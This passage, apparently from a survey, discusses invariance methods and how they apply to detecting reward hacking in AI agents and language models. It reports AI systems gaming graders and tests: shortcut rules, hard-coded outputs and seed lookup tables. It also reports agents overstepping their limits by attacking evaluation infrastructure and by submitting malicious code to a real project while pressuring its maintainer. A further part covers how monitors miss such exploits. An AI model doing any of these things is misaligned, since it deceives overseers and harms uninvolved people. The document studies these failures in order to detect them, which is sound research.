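| Random | 27.3% | 54.0% |
| Ordinary training | 27.3% | 68.9% |
| Wider features, free to change | 43.4% | 66.5% |
| Wider features, frozen | 35.6% | 69.9% |
| Colour removed (oracle) | 72.1% | – |

Freezing the features helped IRMv1, as one would expect if the penalty can't stop a good network from getting worse during training. The method also worked when shape was made more predictive than colour. IRMv1 scored 80.3% on frozen features, and ERM scored 71.7%. A rival method designed to learn the second-easiest feature dropped from 70.9% on the original task to 51.0% on this one.

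On the tissue slides from WILDS, wider features raised accuracy and the penalty made little difference. With settings chosen on data from the training hospitals, ERM scored 66.6% at a new hospital and IRMv1 68.6%, with standard deviations of 7 to 10 points over five runs. On frozen wider features they scored 78.2% and 78.0%, with deviations below 3 points. IRMv1 scored only 69.6% on frozen features from ordinary ERM, so ordinary training had not found enough features here. A third round of feature building lowered both methods to about 73%, because the extra features were weak and had to share the same space.

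Other researchers reduce the capacity to overfit. *RELand* (2023), a system for estimating landmine risk, uses a compact model with a single filter on its inputs, because IRM in large networks tends to overfit and rely on environmental features. Its developers cite two alternatives, pruning a large network or learning a mask that filters out environmental features. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* keeps the large network and extrapolates the IRMv1 penalty beyond the observed distributions to imitate a more varied set of environments.

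IRM's large gains in text classification are consistent with this explanation. In those experiments, IRM trained only a linear layer, so it did not have to learn features and had far fewer parameters with which to memorize examples.

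## From 2020 on: invariance applied to rewards, agents and language models

The methods described so far train a predictor on labelled examples. From 2020 on, researchers also applied invariance to reinforcement learning. Most of this work trains the agent, or the reward that guides it, to ignore whatever changes between environments. More recent work takes an answer that a model has already given, changes the task in a way that should not matter, and checks whether the answer still succeeds. This check only has to compare scores, so it avoids the difficulty IRM had in finding the invariant features, which training for invariance requires.

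### Agents that ignore the scenery

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues looked for features that let an agent cope with new surroundings in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020). A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an agent's task. In each state the agent chooses an action, which earns a reward and affects which state comes next. In a block MDP, the agent sees only observations, such as camera images, and each observation comes from only one hidden state. All environments share states, rewards and dynamics (the rules for moving between states), but the states look different in each. For example, new kitchen wallpaper changes what a dishwashing robot sees but not its job.

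Such an agent needs more than the direct causes of its reward. In CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but future rewards also depend on how fast the cart and pole are moving. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, keeping the direct causes of the reward and everything that influences those causes over time is enough. Their first method finds these variables by applying invariant causal prediction to the reward, then to each cause it finds, and so on. The method has the same guarantees as invariant causal prediction, but the computation it requires also grows exponentially with the number of variables, so it does not suit images.

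For images, they train a network to compress each observation into features that predict the next observation and the reward. They train a second network to predict from those features which environment the image came from, and train the first to make that prediction impossible. Unlike IRM's penalty, this pushes the features towards having the same distribution in every environment, a criterion that would discard X₁ in Example 1. The criterion is safer in a block MDP, because an agent that behaves the same way in two environments should visit the hidden states equally often in both.

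Zhang and colleagues used IRM only as a baseline, and it did worse than their own method. In one test, networks trained on two background colours had to predict the motion of a simulated running robot against new ones. Their method made smaller errors than ordinary training on the pooled data. IRM's error started much higher and fell slowly, and they found it "very brittle to tune". In another test, an agent had to swing up a pole and balance it. The agent received the true state with noise added, plus a noiseless copy multiplied by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 at test. Their method lost much less performance in the test environment than ordinary training or IRM did.

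### Rewards learned from several experts

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that an expert seems to pursue from the expert's behaviour. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) adds the IRMv1 penalty to this process and treats each expert as an environment. The experts share a goal but have different habits, and the learned reward should capture only the goal.

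In the simplest version of the method, the penalty for an expert is the squared distance between the average features of that expert's demonstrations and the average features of the behaviour that the learned reward predicts. If all the experts act in the same surroundings, the predicted behaviour is the same for each of them. The penalty can then be zero only for features whose averages are the same for every expert.

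The main experiments used five simulated walking robots. Ovinnikov and colleagues took ten demonstrations per robot and made them more varied by adding random noise to some of the expert's actions. They learned a reward from the demonstrations, changed the robot's body mass, and trained a new agent from scratch on the learned reward. The table shows how much true reward the new agents earned with AIRL, one of three learning algorithms in the study. The smoothness penalty is a common remedy for overfitting that does not use the differences between experts.

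| Robot | Ordinary training | Smoothness penalty | IRM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2D | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

Across all three algorithms, the IRM penalty beat ordinary training in all 15 comparisons and the smoothness penalty in 14. There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, Ovinnikov and colleagues tried several values of λ, including zero, and reported the best for each robot. This resembles oracle selection in DomainBed, and because zero was an option, the best result could hardly fall below ordinary training. Second, the smoothness penalty achieved most of the gain on three of the five robots in the table, so much of the improvement may have little to do with invariance. Ovinnikov and colleagues say the method's main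 limitation is that it has no automatic way to set λ.

### Reward models for language models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer. People may prefer longer or more flattering responses for reasons unrelated to quality. The reward model learns these preferences, and the language model then learns to exploit them.

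Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, want a reward model whose score would stay the same if only an irrelevant property of the response changed. They call this counterfactual invariance. If Z is the property, say length, and T(z) is the response as it would have been with Z = z, the condition is

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′.

It is hard to check directly whether a response's score would change if its length did, because it is hard to say what a 100-word response would have been at 50 words. Wang and colleagues therefore enforce a weaker condition, that the score should be statistically independent of length. They sort responses into bins by length and penalize differences between the bins' score distributions, measured by maximum mean discrepancy. Unlike IRM, this method requires someone to name the misleading property in advance.

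The weaker condition follows from the stronger one only if length and quality are otherwise unrelated. Suppose careful writers produce longer answers, so that 60% of long answers are good but only 40% of short ones. A reward model that gives every good answer 1 and every bad answer 0 ignores length, but its average score is 0.6 for long answers and 0.4 for short ones, so it is penalized anyway. Wang and colleagues also tried applying the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses. If people always prefer the good answers, this version does not penalize the model, because every preferred answer scores 1 whatever its length.

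In one experiment, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response 80% of the time and to the rejected response otherwise, so flattery was correlated with quality. They also studied response length, discrimination between demographic groups, and shortcuts based on particular concepts. They report that their method reduced the effect of these misleading correlations.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the features of a response into a part that should determine the reward and a part that should not. A network is trained to predict the reward from the second part, while the features are adjusted to make its predictions fail. Like the method of Wang and colleagues, this aims at invariance without IRM's gradient penalty.

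Other researchers have trained the language model itself for invariance. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023) trains a model to perform about equally well across groups of data. Under PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the model's return rose and then fell, while under the new method it rose and levelled off. The method also adjusts how far the model may drift from its starting point, but most of the improvement came from the group training.

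Editing an irrelevant detail in a prompt is much easier than rewriting a response at half its length. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ only in demographic information irrelevant to the task. Standard reinforcement learning made the model more helpful but also increased the differences between its responses to the two prompts, partly because the reward model reacted to demographic cues. The proposed remedy, which compares both responses under the same prompt, made the responses more consistent and kept most of the gain in helpfulness. The study also found that benchmarks that force the model to pick an option missed failures that appeared when it wrote freely.

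### Isomorphic Perturbation Testing

The train puzzles of Helff and colleagues show how an invariance test works on a finished answer. In these puzzles, a model must write a rule that identifies the eastbound trains. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The rule "trains with a red car go east" and the statement "train0 is eastbound" both label the two trains correctly, so a checker that tests only the labels accepts both.

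Isomorphic Perturbation Testing adds a second check:

1. Check the answer on the original puzzle.
2. Rename every train and every car, but leave properties such as colour unchanged.
3. Check the same answer, word for word, on the renamed puzzle.

An answer that passes the first check and fails the second is a shortcut. The statement "train0 is eastbound" fails the second check because train0 no longer exists. The model answers only once, so random variation between answers isn't mistaken for a shortcut. The test also doesn't require access to the model's weights or reasoning.

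Renaming the cars matters as much as renaming the trains. In one answer, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it has any car from a list of named cars. This looks like a general rule but only lists examples, and renaming the trains alone would not have exposed it.

Helff and colleagues found shortcuts only in models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade automatically, such as GPT-5 and Olmo 3. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models produced none. The puzzles have 20 levels of complexity, and the models produced 40 shortcuts in total at levels 1 to 10 and 458 at levels 11 to 20. GPT-5-mini produced 0 shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Helff and colleagues suggest that models turn to shortcuts when a real rule is hard to find, and that they may use some of their extra computation to look for shortcuts.

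Later results support the first suggestion better than the second. In July 2026, the team's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* covered 56 models and effort settings, with 1,000 puzzles each. The harder half of the puzzles again accounted for 92% of all shortcuts. But more effort did not always mean more shortcuts. The table shows the number of shortcuts, with the percentage of puzzles solved by a genuine rule in brackets. (The leaderboard has 83 shortcuts for GPT-5 Mini at high effort, one fewer than the paper.)

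| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 70 (38%) | 368 (47%) | 325 (51%) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 (55%) | 32 (68%) | 83 (80%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4 (44%) | 57 (55%) | 11 (68%) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 (37%) | 5 (50%) | 4 (51%) |

One possible explanation is that extra effort at first helps a model find shortcuts, and then helps it solve puzzles where it would otherwise have used a shortcut. GPT-5 Mini doesn't fit this pattern, at least up to its highest effort setting.

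Seven of the leaderboard's 56 entries, all OpenAI models, produced 94% of the shortcuts, and 30 entries produced none. The full GPT-5 had 4, and most newer models had between 0 and 3. GPT-5.4 Mini had none, and neither did Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 81% of the puzzles. Olmo 3 32B Think also had none, although its successor, Olmo 3.1, had 13. Training on automatically graded tasks therefore does not always produce this behaviour. The leaderboard listed no Claude or GPT-6 models, so it doesn't cover the strongest current systems.

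Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model to test whether the grading can cause shortcuts. They rewarded one copy for passing the original check and the other for passing the check on renamed puzzles. A gap between the two scores opened partway through the first copy's training and kept growing, while the second copy's gap stayed near zero throughout. The experiment is better evidence than the comparison between companies' models, which differ in many ways besides their training rewards. It also shows that an invariance test can serve as a training reward, without any penalty on the model's internal features.

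All of this evidence comes from one kind of puzzle, and Helff and colleagues leave open whether it extends to areas such as mathematics or causal reasoning. These puzzles suit the test unusually well. The names in them carry no meaning, so the researchers know in advance that a correct rule must still work after renaming. A program can also rename the puzzle and check the answer.

### The Evaluator Stress Test

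Most written answers have no single correct form, so developers often use another language model to judge them. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) proposes an invariance test for this situation. The Evaluator Stress Test makes five copies of an answer in a different format, such as paragraphs instead of bullet points, and five more in the same format with different wording. Automatic checks reject copies whose meaning has changed too much.

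Let Δ_f be the average drop in the judge's score when the format changes, and Δ_c the average drop when the wording changes. The test computes

G = Δ_f / (Δ_f + Δ_c + ε),

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. It flags the answer if G exceeds a threshold, which was 0.6 in the main experiments. The idea is that an answer whose score depends mostly on its format is probably exploiting the judge.

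In one example from the paper, a clear summary's score drops by 0.08 when its format changes and by 0.15 when its wording changes, so G is 0.35 and the summary passes. In another, a repetitive answer full of bullet points gets 8.2 out of 10 from the judge and 5.1 from people. Its score from the judge drops by 0.31 when the format changes but rises by 0.12 when the wording changes. That makes G about 1.6, outside the paper's stated range of 0 to 1. The formula works as described only if neither change improves the score.

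A more serious problem is that G means little when both drops are close to zero. This may happen with a good answer, because rewording it without changing its meaning should hardly affect a fair judge's score. Drops of 0.03 and 0.01 would give a G of about 0.75, so the test would flag an answer whose format barely mattered.

For reinforcement learning agents, the paper credits the stress test with 78.4% precision (the share of flagged cases that are real exploits) and 81.7% recall (the share of real exploits that are flagged). According to its appendix, these figures come from six other detectors, which look for signs such as a gap between the reward and the true objective or an unusual sequence of actions. None of the six changes the environment. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same two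 figures for the same six detectors. The figures are therefore not evidence that an invariance test can catch exploits by such agents.

For language models, Akter and colleagues did use the stress test, together with two other detectors. One tracks how well the judge's scores agree with human ratings, and the other checks for invalid reasoning behind correct answers. On 1,200 human-labelled examples, the three together reached 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall. (The higher figures in the abstract, 74.2% and 78.6%, match just one of 32 experimental conditions.) Removing the stress test modestly lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.734 to 0.694.

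Its contribution depends on the type of exploit, as these recall figures in percent show:

| Exploit | Stress test alone | Agreement with people | All three detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting that impresses the judge | 76.4 | 48.2 | 79.1 |
| Confident false statements | 14.2 | 69.8 | 72.3 |
| Agreeing with the user | 11.7 | 67.1 | 70.8 |
| Invented citations | 18.3 | 71.4 | 74.6 |

An invented citation raises the judge's score just as much in a paragraph as in a bullet point, so changing the format doesn't reveal it. Comparing the judge's scores with human ratings catches most of these cases, but human ratings are much more expensive than an automatic test.

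### Lopez-Paz on invariance in reasoning

Lopez-Paz returns to the idea behind IRM in his essay *Against All Likelihood*, dated 2 December 2026. Language models learn to produce likely text, and he argues that likelihood is a poor guide to truth. If the training text repeated "The capital of France is Berlin" often enough, a model would learn to produce that sentence. A person who heard it would reject it if newspapers, teachers and encyclopedias all contradicted it. Lopez-Paz therefore proposes to judge a statement by whether it holds across different sources and circumstances.

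He blames IRM's limited advantage over ERM partly on the difficulty of the two-level problem and partly on labels, which carry very little information for learning a stable mechanism. In Colored MNIST, for example, each label is binary and so carries at most one bit, and the digit's shape accounts for only about 0.19 bits because a quarter of the labels are flipped.

The shortage of information cannot be the whole explanation, because Rosenfeld and colleagues and Kamath and colleagues proved that IRM can fail even with unlimited data. A model's reasoning might also help by showing which features it used. Lopez-Paz imagines a model that writes that it doesn't recognise a bird, but that the bird must be a waterbird because there is water in the background. The label "waterbird" alone would not show that the model had relied on the background.

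He sketches a procedure for language models:

1. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer to a question.
2. Have it answer the question from each perspective and give its reasoning.
3. Ask it what stays the same across those answers.
4. Optionally, train the model on the result.

For a list of symptoms, the model might answer from the perspectives of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. Lopez-Paz's procedure changes the context each time and keeps only what the answers share, whereas a common technique repeats the same question and takes a majority vote. Where two answers disagree, the model can look for the step at which their reasoning diverges. If the answers have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer.

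This is a proposal without experiments, and Lopez-Paz points out several weaknesses. It requires the written reasoning to reflect how the model reached its answer, which is not guaranteed. Helff and colleagues avoid this problem because the answer in their puzzles is itself a rule that a program can apply to the renamed trains. All the perspectives also come from one model with one set of training data, so if the answer in that data is Berlin, it may be Berlin from every perspective. Lopez-Paz suggests adding other models, retrieved documents or experiments as more independent sources. Too many perspectives could also make the answer too general to be useful.

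Someone also has to decide which changes should leave an answer the same. Lopez-Paz draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who defined an objective fact as one that is invariant under all admissible transformations. Nozick acknowledged that this definition is incomplete without a list of admissible transformations. He thought scientists work out that list gradually, revising it together with the facts. Today, as Lopez-Paz notes, people mostly make this choice for AI systems when they select and modify training data. His procedure would let the model suggest the changes, but the result can only be as good as the model's suggestions.

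A poor choice of environments can remove true information as well as false. Lopez-Paz discusses models that keep learning from their users after release. If each period of time counted as an environment, a model that kept only invariant patterns would discard anything that had recently become true. He suggests using unrelated groups of users as environments instead.

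## What the failures imply for detecting exploits

IRM has to discover the environmental features from data, but someone checking an agent for exploits often already suspects a specific one, such as reading an answer key. They can remove the key and see whether the agent still succeeds. That one patch can settle whether the exploit explains the agent's success. The IRM results therefore apply mainly to exploits that nobody has thought of yet.

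Such a check can be wrong in both directions, because a legitimate strategy can fail in the patched environment and an exploit can still succeed there. The failures of IRM suggest several of the reasons. But the theorems about IRM concern classifiers and regressions, so applying them to agents is an argument by analogy. The payoffs and error rates calculated for agents below illustrate that argument and are not published results. The findings on coding tasks, robots and language models come from experiments.

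### When the flaw is known

Developers already patch known flaws before training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grading a model's code in a separate environment, so that the model could not carry changes from its own workspace into the grader. The developers also deleted records of later changes to each project, which could have revealed the reference solution. A model that succeeds on the patched task therefore cannot have copied the fix from those records.

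*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured the effect of such changes on agents that use tools. Hardening the environment cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% and 82.8%). No single measure worked as well as all of them together, which reduced exploits by 87.7%. Better protection of the grading alone reduced them by 41.5%, and tighter file access alone by 36.9%.

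A tester can also plant a known flaw in a task, as *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does, so that a program can detect with certainty whether an agent uses it. Or the tester can leave the existing flaws in place and remove every honest way to succeed, so any success must be an exploit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, once did this by accident. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a misconfigured cybersecurity task that had no solution. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

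### A mix of exploits can pay equally everywhere

Suppose automatic tests and a language-model judge both contribute to the score on a coding task, and an agent has learned two tricks. Trick A hard-codes the outputs the tests expect, and trick B adds comments that raise the judge's score. The payoffs below reuse the environment means from the linear example, (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, −1), and honest work earns 2 points in every version of the task.

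| Version of the task | Trick A | Trick B | Half A, half B | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests count for more | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Judge counts for more | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Judge penalizes the comments | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |

With only the first two versions, a tester would catch an agent that used either trick alone, because its score would change between them. The even mix scores 2 points in both, the same as honest work, so only the third version exposes it. The counting is the same as in the linear theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Requiring equal scores in n versions puts n − 1 equations on the amounts of each trick, so with k tricks and k or fewer versions, some combination always satisfies them mathematically. With k + 1 versions, none does unless some of the equations happen to be redundant.

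Unlike a linear predictor, an agent cannot use a trick a negative number of times, which helps the tester. Between the first and third versions, trick A falls from 3 points to 2 and trick B from 1 to −1, so every mix of the two also loses points. Those two versions alone would have been enough to detect the tricks. One patch that lowers the points from every suspected trick is more useful than several patches that each favour a different one.

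A linear predictor applies the same weights everywhere, but an agent can also choose a different trick for each version of a task. If it recognises which version it is in, it can use A in the first, B in the second and A in the third, earning 3, 3 and 2 points and never doing worse than honest work. Adding versions would expose it only if one of them made every trick unprofitable, so the thresholds for IRM are too optimistic for agents that start afresh in each version. Isomorphic Perturbation Testing avoids this problem by checking one fixed answer on both puzzles, but a fixed list of actions may make no sense once an agent's surroundings have changed.

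In practice, nobody knows how many tricks there are, and a search can miss some of them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* used language models to search for exploits in 49 coding tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits in 11 tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three separate runs, which together covered 35 different tasks. Each run therefore missed at least six tasks that another run exploited.

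### Good behaviour near the tested versions

Rosenfeld and colleagues' non-linear predictor ignores the environmental features near the training data and uses them almost everywhere else. Code can have the same structure. In the public training data that the audit examined, one agent had submitted a program that recognised the random seeds used by the tests and looked up the answers in a table the agent had written. The program would pass those tests however many times they were run, but that would not be evidence that it works on other seeds.

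Task length can matter too. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, exploits were rare in tasks with one or two steps, moderately more common with three or four, and much more common with five. Someone who had tested only the short tasks, even in many variants, would have underestimated how common exploits were in longer ones.

More trials of the same kind do not establish how an agent will behave with other kinds of patches or on different tasks. Suppose an agent completes 300 independent trials of a patched task without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of that record would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 1%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%, but only for that kind of patch and for tasks like those in the trials.

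Spreading the same 300 trials over ten kinds of patch loosens the bound for each kind to about 9.5%, because each gets only 30 trials. In return, the tester learns a little about kinds that nobody has tried. Suppose the ten kinds were drawn at random from all the kinds that matter, and 30 trials were enough to show whether the agent fails on each. Ten clean results would still be compatible with failure on up to 26% of the remaining kinds. Assuming a random draw is also generous, since people tend to test the patches they find easiest to write.

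Such bounds can mislead. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested whether eight models would try to deliver malicious code to uninvolved outsiders during 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Claude Opus 5.5 never did in 300 runs. But each scenario appeared three times, and if repetitions tend to turn out alike, the effective number of trials is closer to 100 and the bound closer to 3%. Recent models also often recognise tests, so a clean record may show only how they behave when tested.

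GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code either, in 500 runs, which would put the upper bound on the rate at 0.6% if the runs were independent. But when the same researchers had it take over an attack already under way, it often continued it. The second experiment used a broader measure, which counted preparing an attack as well as attempting one. It also started from a different situation, and the 500 clean runs were of little use in predicting what GPT-5.5 would do there.

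### Equal scores, different reasons

An agent's average score can hide exploits, much as cancelling errors hid the use of colour in Kamath and colleagues' two-bit example. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a tester who compared only the success rates before and after the hardening would have concluded that it made no difference. The benchmark revealed the exploits only because it recorded them separately.

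GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 also had clean records for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 did not attack, the reason in its written reasoning was mostly that attacking was outside the task or harmful. For GPT-5.5, the reason was mostly practical obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models like GPT-5.5 in this respect might attack more often where attacking is easier. A tester could check this by removing the obstacles in a simulated version. Two models with the same score might then behave very differently.

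Models give unreliable answers when asked for their reasons, although asking would be simpler than changing the task. In AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not discuss the cheating. AISI therefore treats neither the answers nor the written reasoning as sufficient. Changing the task at least tests what a behaviour depends on without relying on the model's account.

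### Detectors that learn from examples

Unlike a patch, a detector that learns from labelled examples has parameters to fit. Wald and colleagues proved that, in their linear setting, no method can reliably find an invariant classifier among those that fit every training example. Suppose a company trains a detector on 800 labelled runs from one collection of tasks and 100 from another. By analogy, a large network that fits all 900 perfectly may rely on features specific to exploits in the first collection, such as a particular file name, and miss exploits elsewhere. The theorem does not cover such detectors, but the paper's remedy of learning features from some runs and imposing invariance on others seems sensible for them too. The developers should then test the detector on a collection of tasks used in neither step.

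Even a detector without special training can depend on clues that may disappear. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate how suspicious an agent's work looked. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, the model caught 82% of exploits when it could read the agent's full reasoning, but 44% when it could see only the actions and their results. In a separate comparison, the reasoning remained but no longer mentioned the exploit openly, and detection worsened most for exploits that resemble ordinary work, such as replacing an algorithm with a simpler one.

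The lower figure would be a serious problem where exploits are rare. If 1% of runs contained an exploit, and a monitor caught 44% of those but also flagged 5% of honest runs, about eleven of every twelve flagged runs would be honest. A patch aimed at the suspected flaw could help separate true alarms from false ones.

### Flaws that every version shares

Comparing versions of a task cannot expose a flaw that is the same in all of them, just as comparing photos across countries cannot expose a model's reliance on grass if grass is equally common behind the cows in every country. The most likely such flaw is a gap in the tests. One submission in the audited training data loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have and still passed the tests. Renaming the variables, rewording the instructions or grading in a separate environment would not have exposed the mistake, because each version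 would have kept the same incomplete tests.

Gaps of this kind are fairly common. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* took 873 submissions that had passed their tests and compared them with the correct fixes. A language-model reviewer judged 60 of them (6.9%) to be wrong. Other model reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%, though no person checked the labels.

Once someone has found a wrong submission, closing the gap in the tests is often easy. The audit produced a valid repair test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in this training data. Finding the gap is harder, and generating more versions from the same template does not help, because versions that share a grader also share its blind spots. Versions with independently written graders should do better, unless the writers make the same mistake. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a different safeguard, used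 alongside its two patches, in which language models looked through successful solutions for signs that the model had exploited gaps in the tests.

### Misconduct that survives a change of scenario

In July 2026, AISI challenged Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that internet access was on and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the task that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

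During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the simulation. If that mistake explained the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. AISI's October 2026 replay, which Järviniemi and colleagues carried out, tested this in three steps:

1. Take the summary of the model's work so far, from just before it submitted the malicious code, and replace misleading words such as "persona".
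2. Add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real.
3. Let the model continue with simulated tools and no internet access, and separately ask it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers then added a section explicitly prohibiting the attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The explicit prohibition therefore worked much better than evidence of harm.

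All the models in the main comparison except Opus 5.5, six of the seven, frequently continued the attack in conditions where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. Mythos 5 still misbehaved when the scenario changed completely, trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs on the 100 new challenges. All of these experiments used cybersecurity tasks, so they do not show how often models would misbehave in other work.

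Anyone who took persistence as a sign of legitimacy would have approved this attack. The additions removed the excuse for the route that Mythos 5 was using but left the route open, and a well-behaved agent would have changed course. This suggests that an invariance test needs a second test alongside it, which makes changes that should alter an agent's behaviour and checks that they do. An agent that ignores all evidence of harm would pass an invariance test, just as a model that always predicts 0 satisfies the practical IRM condition.

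### Legitimate strategies that fail

Tests can also raise false alarms. *Sim-to-Real* (2018) describes a controller for Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. The controller worked in simulation, but the real robot often sank to the ground or could not lift its feet. The simulator assumed that a motor's turning force rises in proportion to the current, but in real motors the force levels off.

*Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (2018) reproduced the failure entirely in simulation. It trained a controller with ideal motors and then switched to a realistic motor model, which amounts to patching the environment. The robot again tended to sink. The simple rule would classify the controller's strategy as an exploit because its success vanished after the patch. But the controller had been walking as its designers wanted, using the force its motors supplied. A patch can therefore make a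 strategy fail by removing something it properly relied on, and the rule would mistake this for removing a flaw.

A controller that could adapt its strategy to the new motors did walk with them. Allowing some adaptation before judging an agent might therefore reduce false alarms, although the agent could also use it to find another exploit. False alarms are especially likely with robots. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) notes that even small errors in modelling friction or the stiffness of the ground can destabilise walking controllers that otherwise work.

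Sometimes the patch is wrong. In the audit of coding tasks, language models wrote new tests to block known exploits, and 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct fix. Suppose that one success in ten is an exploit, and that a test catches 80% of exploits but also rejects 62% of correct solutions. A rejection then raises the probability of an exploit from 10% to only about 13%. If the test rejected 5% of correct solutions instead, a rejection would raise the probability to 64%.

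The obvious safeguard is to run a known honest solution through the patched version first. Asking another language model whether the patch works is a poor substitute. In the audit, the researchers ran code to check 61 of the judge's verdicts that a test blocked an exploit, and 30 were wrong. The judge also classified seven exploitable tasks as repaired, but only one was.

The honest solution is also a fair baseline, because a patch can make a task harder for everyone, much as the added noise in Example 1 raises even the correct rule's error. If an agent's score and the honest solution's score both fall by half, the agent has not necessarily cheated. An honest agent can also fail by chance. One that solves a task 70% of the time will fail a single rerun 30% of the time, but will fail five in a row only about 0.2% of the time.

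A reference solution can be too narrow a standard. Of the 873 submissions in the audit, 169 behaved differently from the correct fix on a case that the instructions described. The reviewer judged 60 of these wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. Many of the harmless ones differed only in details such as the order or format of their output. Calling every difference an exploit would have produced more false alarms than correct ones. Even code written on request as an exploit can be correct. When the attacking model could not see the correct fix, 28 of its 91 successful attempts were that fix.

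### Choosing patches requires a view of intent

A patched environment is supposed to remove a flaw while leaving the intended task unchanged, so whoever builds one must decide what the designer intended. Suppose an agent solves arithmetic problems by running a calculator program, and it fails when a patch removes the program. The patch exposed an exploit if the designer wanted to measure mental arithmetic, but it removed a legitimate tool if the designer wanted correct answers, and the scores are the same in both cases.

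In cybersecurity tests, the difference between solving the task and cheating can be small, because the task is to break into computers. AISI defines cheating as taking an action that is out of scope or against the rules to reach the goal in a way that the task was not meant to permit, or should not permit. Using a weakness in the target network is therefore a solution, while using a similar weakness in the machine that runs the evaluation is cheating. Patching either weakness could make an agent's success vanish, so the tester can tell which result indicates cheating only by checking the scope of the task.

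The same question applies to the robot. The Minitaur controller did its job for someone studying walking in simulation, but someone who wanted a robot to cross a real floor would say it relied on a flaw in the simulator, even if nobody would call that cheating. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, whom Lopez-Paz quotes, made the general point that identifying the essential features of a problem means defining which changes leave it essentially the same.

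Written instructions do not always specify what the designer wanted. In 15 of the harmless cases in the coding audit, the agent's submission followed the instructions more closely than the official fix did. A tester who built patches around the official fix would have penalised the agent for following the instructions.

Patches can still be useful. Often everyone agrees about the intent, for example that the names of trains in a logic puzzle should not affect the answer. Where people might disagree, the tester can write down which resources the agent may use and which changes should not matter, before seeing how the agent succeeds. Otherwise the tester can easily find something that an unwelcome solution depends on and call it a flaw.

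### What each result supports

The last column separates what follows from experiments or direct checks from what depends on the analogy with IRM or on calculation.

| Test result | What it supports | What it leaves open | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success vanishes repeatedly, while a known honest solution still passes | The success depended on something the patch removed | Whether the designer meant to allow it | Direct check |
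| Success vanishes, with no honest solution for comparison | Weak evidence of an exploit | A faulty patch, bad luck or the loss of a legitimate resource | Coding and robot experiments |
| Success survives a patch for one suspected flaw | The agent can succeed without that flaw | All other flaws | Direct check |
| The score stays the same across several varied patches | A fixed mix of a few exploits is unlikely | Flaws that all versions share, and agents that switch exploits | Analogy with IRM |
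| No failures in 300 independent trials of one kind of patch | A failure rate below about 1% for that kind, with 95% confidence | Other kinds of patch and more distant situations | Calculation |
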